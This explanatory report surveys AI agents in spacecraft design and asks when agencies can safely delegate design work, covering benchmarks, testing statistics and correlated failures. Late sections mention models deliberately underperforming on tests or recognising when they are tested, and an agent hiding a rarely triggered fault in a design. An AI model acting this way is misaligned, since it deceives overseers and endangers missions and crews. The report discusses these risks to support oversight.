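For a large project, the system's most useful feature may be that it tracks which results depend on which others. When the researchers changed the mixture in a test, the system marked 24 stored results across 11 stages as out of date. It also blocked a stress simulation from running on an old geometry file. With these checks switched off, it marked none of the 24 results and accepted the old file. Failures to pass on information between teams helped destroy the Mars Climate Orbiter, and this kind of tracking could prevent some failures of this kind.

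He and colleagues did not build or fire the chamber, and they say their simulations can't establish whether it would ignite properly, burn stably or survive repeated use. They also didn't ask engineers to design the same chamber for comparison. They estimate that the language model cost about 33 yuan, compared with 210 for manual work, but they assumed the manual work would take three hours at 70 yuan an hour and left out the cost of supervision and software.

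RocketAgent is good evidence that an agent can carry a design through several coupled steps and recover when one of them fails. A single coordinator holds the whole plan and uses everything else as a tool. A group of agents might do as well or better, but nobody has tested one on this task.

### Orbits, schedules and constellations

Spacecraft designers also have to choose orbits and plan what each satellite will do. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on seven kinds of mission planning, with five test cases of each kind. Each agent was given the mission's data, a set of software libraries and two hours to write its own planning program and submit a plan. A separate checker tested the plan against the physics and scored it from 0 to 100.

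The table compares the best agent on each task with the best available specialised solver, a program written for that kind of problem:

| Task | Best agent | Best solver | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing time on deep-space antennas | 69.45 | 61.59 | +7.86 |
| Designing a constellation that revisits targets often | 76.50 | 70.98 | +5.52 |
| Adding relay satellites to a network | 64.91 | 61.79 | +3.12 |
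| Choosing which photographs to take | 61.92 | 60.92 | +1.00 |
| Scheduling agile observation satellites | 72.91 | 75.95 | −3.04 |
| Covering a region | 73.15 | 86.44 | −13.29 |
| Taking stereo images | 68.91 | 96.05 | −27.14 |

Two of the tasks that agents won, revisits and relays, involve design, because the agent chooses how many satellites to add and where. So agents can already match good specialised software on some mission architecture problems, at least in simulation.

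The leads on these four tasks are less solid than they look. Each row shows the best of five agents, and no single agent beat the solvers on all four. Each task also has only five cases. For the antenna task, where the lead is largest, the solver's scores came from earlier publications. Wang and colleagues add that the solvers' plans are not the best possible, so an agent can beat them without finding the best plan.

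The agents were also unreliable. Of 175 runs, 12.6% ended with an invalid plan and another 9.1% with a valid plan that scored zero. One agent, Kimi K2.6, submitted valid plans for all 35 cases but averaged 0.25 out of 100 on stereo imaging. Its satellites took photographs that were allowed, but most couldn't be combined into stereo pairs. Some failures on this task came from an ambiguous instruction, which a human planner might have asked about.

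Successful agents tended to check their work with the supplied checker. In one run, an agent's calculation of a satellite's position was off by 17.6 km. After the checker rejected its plan, the agent found the mismatch, rewrote the calculation and produced a valid constellation. In several runs, agents never called the checker.

Based on their results, Wang and colleagues argue against relying directly on such agents in real missions, though models released since this test could well score higher. They compared complete agents with one another and with solvers, but did not compare a group of agents with a single agent.

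Other researchers also avoid giving the agent direct control of the spacecraft. *PLUTO* (2026) presents an agent that turns a plain-language description of a rendezvous between two spacecraft into a formal optimisation problem for a numerical solver. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a language model runs the experiments that produce and test a spacecraft's control software, but never commands the spacecraft. Both use the language model to set up work for programs whose results engineers can check.

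The word "agent" can be misleading in this field. In *AI-based digital engineering software to support VLEO satellite constellation design*, Taylor (2025) reports that Redwire will use an "agent-based" tool to help design a constellation in very low Earth orbit. The agents in agent-based modelling are usually simulated objects that follow set rules, such as the satellites themselves, rather than AI systems working on the design.

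### Requirements, testing and operations

For the earliest and latest stages, there are more proposals than results. *Workshop Summary Report* (Crill and Siegler, 2025) summarises a NASA workshop in March 2025 where about 60 specialists discussed new technology for space telescopes. They thought AI could search the records of old missions, find contradictions in long lists of requirements and compare the cost and schedule of rival concepts. During construction and testing, it could inspect parts with cameras and spot small anomalies in test data.

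The report calls some of these tools ready now, but most of its examples describe what AI could do. In one example with a reported result, a digital model of NASA's Orion crew capsule helped people answer questions about flight operations days faster and with about a tenth of the staff effort. But the capsule already existed, and the model didn't design anything. The workshop also isn't independent support for Evolved Structures, because McClelland was one of the speakers.

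The participants wanted AI to work as a co-pilot and expected AI-generated designs to pass the same validation as any other design. NASA likewise puts evolved structures through its ordinary stress checks.

AI has come furthest in operating spacecraft. NASA's Mars rovers use machine vision to navigate unfamiliar ground on their own, because signals from Earth take too long to steer them (Wang, 2025, *Space AI*). A newer example is the satellite YAM-9, which Nield reported on in July 2026 (*In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*). According to 24 Канал's *Супутник уперше сам зрозумів, що бачить із космосу* (in Ukrainian), the satellite's software consists of three agents. One coordinates the work, another classifies and describes images, and a third answers the operators' questions.

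The system sorted 7,960 satellite images on the ground with 88.2% accuracy, and it had completed two sessions in orbit. This small multi-agent system works in space, though nobody has reported whether one agent could have done all three jobs. Recognising a bridge in a photograph is also very different from designing a satellite.

### Whether AI has designed a complete spacecraft

Proteus Space (2025) announced the launch of Mercury One, a satellite with four payloads that it calls the first AI-designed spacecraft. Mercury One belongs to a class of small satellites that travel on the adapter ring beneath a larger one. The company says it went from a blank sheet to a launch-ready satellite in nine months.

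The schedule seems to have been unusually fast. The company said 13 months before its launch window that it had not started designing the satellite and didn't yet know the size of the payloads, according to SpaceNews. UC Davis, which supplied one of the payloads, also gave 13 months as the planned time from full approval to launch.

The software did less than "AI-designed" suggests. In SatNow's *Proteus Space's AI Design Platform Selects GomSpace for Groundbreaking Satellite Mission*, Proteus Space's chief executive said that it picks components from a database based on their maturity, delivery time, cost and performance. *Lockheed Martin вложилась в ИИ, который проектирует спутники за минуты* (2026), a Russian report on Lockheed Martin's investment in the company, adds that the database holds more than 300 components with flight experience from 70 manufacturers. The software can generate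 hundreds of layouts within minutes by calculating which combinations are physically feasible and meet the mission's requirements.

According to the same report, this design process uses no machine learning or language models. Whether it counts as AI is partly a matter of definition, since the algorithm behind the ST5 antenna wasn't a language model either. But it is closer to a very good configurator, the sort of program that lets a customer put together a computer from compatible parts. It isn't a network of agents or the kind of AI that the delegation argument is about.

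It also isn't clear how many of the decisions the software made. Proteus Space hasn't published a comparison with a satellite designed without the software, and its staff carried out the assembly, testing and launch preparations. In 2024 the company aimed to design such satellites in 30 days, according to Aviation Week's *Proteus Space Raises $4.2m To Develop AI-Designed Satellites*. The nine months for Mercury One include building and testing, so they don't show whether the company met that target.

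Apart from this claim, there seems to be no published case of AI designing a complete spacecraft, and none at all of language-model agents doing so, alone or in a group. This is based on only three search queries, one each for research papers, web pages and news. The search did not cover publications by the European Space Agency or other manufacturers. A less publicised case could exist, and companies may have unpublished ones.

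The table shows how far AI has come at each stage. "Not shown" means the search found proposals but no results. Only one entry, the satellite that describes its own photographs, has several AI agents working together.

| Stage | Furthest result | What achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission need and requirements | Not shown | Suggestions from the workshop that Crill and Siegler summarise |
| Architecture of a single spacecraft | Shown in flight, according to the company | Proteus Space's software, which uses no machine learning |
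| Orbits and constellations | Shown in simulation only | The agents that Wang and colleagues tested |
| Subsystem sizing | Shown in simulation only | The single agent that He and colleagues built |
| Detailed parts | Shown in flight | The ST5 antenna; evolved structures also exist as hardware |
| Building and testing | Not shown | Suggestions from the same workshop |
| Flight operations | Shown in flight | Mars rovers; the three agents on YAM-9 |
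| Complete spacecraft from AI agents | Not shown | – |

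## Checking AI designs and deciding whether to delegate

A space agency doesn't need to follow how a network of agents arrived at a design if it can check the result. A program can quickly calculate whether a proposed tour of ten asteroids stays within the propellant limit, even though nobody could compare every possible tour. The calculation doesn't show that the tour is the best one, but an agency usually doesn't need to know that.

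### A bracket, a landing program and a wrong requirement

A bracket is easy to check. Engineers bolt it to a test rig, pull on it with more force than it will meet in flight, and see whether it bends or breaks. This test works however strange the shape is, which is one reason evolved structures were a good place to start.

Flight software is harder to check because its failures can be rare. Suppose a landing program fails only when two sensors disagree just as a thruster fires, which happens once in 100,000 landings. A thousand simulated landings would miss the fault about 99% of the time.

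Testing a design against its requirements won't show whether the requirements themselves are wrong. Suppose the agency asks for a lander that stays upright on slopes of up to 5 degrees, but the landing site has slopes of 12 degrees. Verification would miss the mistake because it only compares the design with its stated requirements. Catching it requires validation, which checks whether the requirements are right for the mission, in this case by comparing the slope requirement with a map of the site.

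A cautious engineer might set the legs wider apart than necessary, and the lander might survive, but an optimiser told to save mass would move them closer together until the lander only just passed at 5 degrees.

### How much testing can show

If a design fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials:

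(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 landings without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the lander fails less than once in 1,000 landings. If it failed more often than that, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 3,000 successes. If one of the landings had failed, they would need about 4,700 landings in total to make the same claim. If they then fix the fault, they have a new design and, strictly speaking, have to start counting again.

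Nobody can land a spacecraft on the Moon 3,000 times, so most of the trials have to be simulations. Simulating that many landings is practical. At ten minutes each, 3,000 landings would take 500 hours on one computer. Ten thousand computers could run three million in about two days, enough to support a claim of one failure in a million.

But the rule works only if the trials are representative, meaning that they resemble real landings in every way that matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would destroy the lander, such as dust thrown up by the exhaust. The risk then stays near 1% no matter how many simulated landings go well, so engineers can't get it down to one in a million by adding computing power.

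Some systems have to be far more reliable than a lander. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control things like aircraft in flight, where the usual requirement is extreme. For a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, the software must run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

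| Copies running at once | Expected duration of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few for a confident estimate, so a proper test would take longer still.

Extrapolating from how fast a program improves as developers remove bugs may not let them avoid the wait. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

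They found one exception, software that acts rarely but runs quickly, which could be tested in a reasonable time. A program that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a day would need only about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that systems that act rarely usually take much longer than a tenth of a second to process an input. Still, a program that plans one course correction a day is a better candidate for this testing than one that fires the landing thrusters.

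Testing is still useful despite these results. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that scientists can justify only fairly modest claims, and a claim of one failure in 1,000 is modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts they can in every case. The limits also apply to software that people write. Butler and Finelli were writing about human programmers, so their argument gives no reason to prefer people to AI without other evidence about how reliable each is.

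### What a proof covers

A formal proof shows that a program does what its written specification requires for every possible input, which testing can't do. AI systems already write proofs that software can check step by step, so an agency could require a network to deliver a proof with every program. The agency's engineers would then have to understand the specification, which may be much shorter than the program, and trust the proof checker.

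The specification can still be wrong. Butler and Finelli point out that software can only be correct or incorrect relative to its specification, so a proof would confirm only that the lander copes with the 5-degree slopes in its specification. A proof about software also relies on assumptions about the hardware. Suppose the specification requires the program to switch off the engine when a leg sensor detects the ground. If the leg's vibration triggers the sensor 40 metres up, a program that follows the specification will switch off the engine at that height, and the lander will fall.

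Proofs are also practical only for some designs. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system for it from the beginning. Reliability calculations likewise require few interacting components, whose failures must affect each other in simple ways. An agency that insisted on proofs might therefore have to give up the tightly coupled designs that people would be most likely to overlook, though it could still benefit from the network's speed.

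### Asking AIs to check one another

People who can't check a design themselves could ask other AI systems to review it. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 5% of flaws. If they miss them independently, the probability that all three miss a given flaw is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if they share a blind spot that covers 4% of flaws, all three miss at least 1 in 25, which is 320 times as many. In a design with 200 flaws, at least eight would get through on average, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't catch them.

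Each reviewer has the same 5% miss rate in both cases, so testing reviewers one at a time can't reveal the difference.

Engineers hoped for this kind of independence long before they had AI. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions fail independently. The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the project. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

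The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply there would have been about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at JPL, also made several of the same mistakes as others.

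Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one problem and that the programs were short, with at most 1,004 lines. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it never works.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess is smaller than it was for the students, but this doesn't show that the AI programs were more independent, because a case in which two programs fail counts the same as one in which twenty do.

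Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 ways of choosing three programs from the 48, the average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group of three. In 11,844 groups, about two-thirds of the total, the majority was never wrong on this test. The figures imply that the other 5,452 groups failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program. Without a trusted reference program, an agency could not easily tell which kind of group it had.

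Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, while Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they studied came from ambiguities or gaps in theirs. If poor specifications caused the errors, writing better ones would make AI reviewers more independent, but a third experiment suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems with precise specifications, and programs by twelve models still failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

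In that experiment, having five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and the share dropped below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts. An agency that wants AI reviewers should therefore take them from different developers, but it still shouldn't multiply their miss rates together, because the reviewers may miss the same flaws. For the same reason, a group of voters whose errors are correlated is equivalent to only a small number of independent voters.

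Some proposals for AI checking would reward shared mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes several ways for agents to certify one another's work. In one, several agents judge a result and those in the majority share a payment. If most of them have the same blind spot, an agent that notices a flaw the others miss loses money. In another, each agent checks the agents it hired and passes on a signed statement that it has done so. The signatures show who approved what, but if one model wrote and checked everything, additional signatures provide little extra assurance.

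Engineers can look for a shared blind spot by planting flaws in a design and counting how many get past every reviewer. By the rule of three, they would have to plant 3,000 flaws and see all of them caught to claim that the reviewers jointly miss fewer than 1 in 1,000. The test is also limited to the kinds of flaw that the engineers can think of.

Even this kind of evidence is not enough for extremely reliable systems. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Experiments at these levels of reliability can disprove independence but can't establish it.

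Knight and Leveson suggest copying hardware designers, who study how several parts could fail for the same reason and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. For an AI-designed lander, this could mean combining one AI review with a physical drop test and a calculation by an engineer who hasn't seen the network's answer.

### A rule for deciding

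Checks like these leave some risk, and the agency has to decide whether the savings justify it. A simple rule is to delegate if

S > Δp × L

Here S is what the agency saves by delegating, Δp is how much delegating adds to the probability of failure, and L is the loss if the mission fails. The largest added risk worth accepting is S/L. For a saving of $30 million, this gives:

| Loss if the mission fails | Largest acceptable added risk | Clean trials needed |
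|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 5 percentage points | 60 |
| $10 billion | 0.3 percentage points | 1,000 |

The number of trials comes from the rule of three, but the calculation is too strict because it assumes that a human design would never fail. If a human design for the $600 million mission would fail 4% of the time, the agency could accept a network design that fails up to 9% of the time, and about 33 trials without a failure would be enough. If delegating makes failure less likely, Δp is negative, and the agency should delegate even if doing so saves nothing.

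S has to include the cost of checking. Tomašev and colleagues note that for critical tasks, monitoring an AI system closely can cost so much that giving the work to people is cheaper.

Cheaper AI has a limited effect on how much added risk the agency should accept, because delegating can't save more than the agency would have paid people. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if current trends continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold every year. If engineers would charge $40 million for a design and the network costs $10 million, delegating saves $30 million, which justifies up to 5 percentage points of added risk on the $600 million mission. If the network became free, the saving would rise to $40 million and the acceptable added risk to 6.7 points. Cheaper AI might affect the decision more by making thorough checks affordable.

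### What the rule leaves out

For a new kind of design, nobody knows Δp. Engineers might say only that it lies between 0.1 and 10 percentage points. The expected loss on the $600 million mission is then between $0.6 million and $60 million, which could be far less than a $30 million saving or twice as much. The agency would have to narrow the range with more tests or keep the decision with people until it could.

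The rule also measures all losses in money. An agency can't replace a crew as it can a probe, so it may reasonably limit the risk to people regardless of how much money a design would save.

Repeating the decision can create a risk that the rule doesn't account for. Suppose using a network raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points on each of 20 missions. If the added risk comes from unrelated flaws, the agency should expect to lose about one extra mission. If it comes from a single flaw in all 20 designs, there is a 5% chance of losing every mission. The expected loss is the same, but an agency might not survive losing its whole fleet. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence on a few underlying models, which they call cognitive monoculture.

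Someone also has to answer for the result. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without real control over a decision is there mainly to take the blame. An engineer who has one afternoon to sign a 10,000-page design is in that position. They propose liability firebreaks, points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything the agents below it do or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Since an AI agent can't go to prison or pay damages itself, a company or insurer would in practice have to take on the liability.

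The rule is hardest to apply to a system with aims of its own, because Δp then depends on those aims as well as the system's competence. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests or recognised that they were being tested. With such a system, good behaviour during trials is weak evidence about behaviour afterwards, and the rule of three no longer applies.

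A finished design can't detect whether it is being tested, but an agent could hide a fault in it that tests would probably miss. If software misbehaves only when it receives one particular 32-bit number, a random 32-bit input has about one chance in four billion of triggering the fault. Engineers would have to find such a fault by reading the code, or prove that the software doesn't have one.

### Degrees of delegation

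An agency doesn't have to choose between doing everything itself and handing over the whole spacecraft. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, in which an agent carries out a narrow task to a strict specification, from open-ended delegation, in which it can divide up a goal and choose its own intermediate steps. Applied to spacecraft, this suggests a scale:

| Degree | What the AI decides | What people decide |
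|---|---|---|
| Proposing options | Which ten tank designs to offer | Which tank to use, if any |
| Fixed task | The shape of a bracket | The loads, the limits and the acceptance test |
| Design with approval | How to divide the job and what to propose for each part | Whether the design passes each review |
| Decisions within limits | Any change that stays within the agreed mass, cost and safety margins | The limits and all exceptions |
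| Full authority | The whole design and its release for construction | The goal of the mission |

Delegation begins with fixed tasks, where the AI makes a decision that nobody intends to redo. An agent with full authority would also have to judge moral questions reliably, such as how much risk to a crew is acceptable. Tomašev and colleagues say that people may never choose to grant agents full authority, because current agents badly lack that ability.

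They suggest giving an agent more freedom the more easily people can verify and reverse its work. Designs are unusual because they are almost completely reversible until someone starts building. An agency could let a network change the tank a thousand times on a computer, then require human approval before anyone cuts metal and again before launch.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose splitting a job until every piece can be checked precisely, and delegating only those pieces. This suits brackets and antennas. For parts that depend on each other, such as a lander's engine, tank and legs, the agency would also need to test the complete lander, which is the most expensive kind of test.

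An agent could earn more freedom through a good record. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority, and they warn that agents could inflate their reputation by taking only easy jobs. Even an honest record may not apply to a new kind of task. Designing 60 brackets without an error would support a claim that the agent gets fewer than one bracket in 20 wrong, but not a claim about how well it designs fuel tanks.

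Human approval also becomes a less reliable check if people have to give it too often. Tomašev and colleagues expect supervisors who face constant requests to start approving them by habit. They recommend letting low-risk steps through and requiring a written justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

The specialists at NASA's workshop on new technology preferred AI as a co-pilot and would be comfortable with the lower degrees of delegation in the table, though their suggestions don't bind the agency. Crill and Siegler report that the specialists considered NASA's emphasis on reliability essential but thought it could also keep useful innovations out. An agency would be making that mistake if it demanded 3,000 failure-free trials before letting an AI shape a bracket, because pulling the bracket once on a test rig gives better evidence.

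### Whether to delegate more

Delegating more could save time as well as money. The launch window for Mars opens about every 26 months, so a team that finishes a month late may have to wait two years for the next one. If a network could prevent that delay, the agency should include two years of salaries and storage in S.

People who favour delegation can also point to human mistakes. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after several people had noticed a problem, and Knight and Leveson's students had the same blind spots even though they shared no code. Human reviewers aren't independent either. No one has landed a human-designed spacecraft 3,000 times to prove that it is safe, so it would be unfair to demand this only of AI.

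This is a good reply to anyone who wants certainty from AI and accepts much less from people. But engineers have other reasons to trust a human design. It usually resembles spacecraft that have already flown, and reviewers can ask its designers why they made each choice. Engineers could extend much of that trust to a network that made small changes to proven designs. The case for delegation, though, is supposed to rest on designs no person would have found, and those have the least precedent.

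People gradually lose skills when they delegate design. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately giving people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, to keep them in practice. They also suggest that experts explain each judgement in detail or describe in advance how a design might fail. Delegation then saves less, but people keep the ability to check the network and to manage without it.

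Delegating design can look worthwhile on each mission but lose money overall if an agency becomes dependent on the network. Suppose an agency closes its design office and saves $30 million on each of five missions, or $150 million in total. If there is a 50% chance that the network later proves unreliable and the agency has to rebuild the office for $400 million, the expected cost of rebuilding is $200 million, which is more than the agency saved. Each decision to delegate looked worthwhile because it left out that cost.

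Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to whole societies, arguing that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. In their account, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. If AI replaces that work, this dependence ends and people also become less able to steer. People without wages have less to spend, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from AI can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in their favour.

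Spacecraft design is a tiny part of any economy, but two of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would affect it directly. The first is competition, since a contractor that keeps strict human oversight may lose bids to one that doesn't. The second is that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Students might avoid propulsion engineering because they think it has no future, and the agency could run short of engineers before any network was good enough to take over. The agency would then have to delegate whether or not the decision rule favoured doing so. The rule also leaves out the wider harm, because the agency keeps the whole saving while everyone shares the loss of human influence.

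One reply is that when earlier machines replaced human work, people moved on to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people at almost all mental work. That is a forecast, which the evidence from spacecraft design can't settle. Another critic, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled, people would keep the work that AI couldn't do, and with it much of their influence. This weakens the prediction of permanent disempowerment more than it weakens the worry about skills, because students and employers act on what they expect AI to do.

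People might also stay rich by owning AI companies or receiving government payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility, at least in a milder version of their scenario, but argue that people would still lose influence over what the economy produces. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the process, which makes their argument hard to turn into advice for a single agency. Its contracts could at least require human approval of major design decisions. Bidders then couldn't undercut each other by dropping oversight, though the agency might still fall behind a rival that didn't require it.
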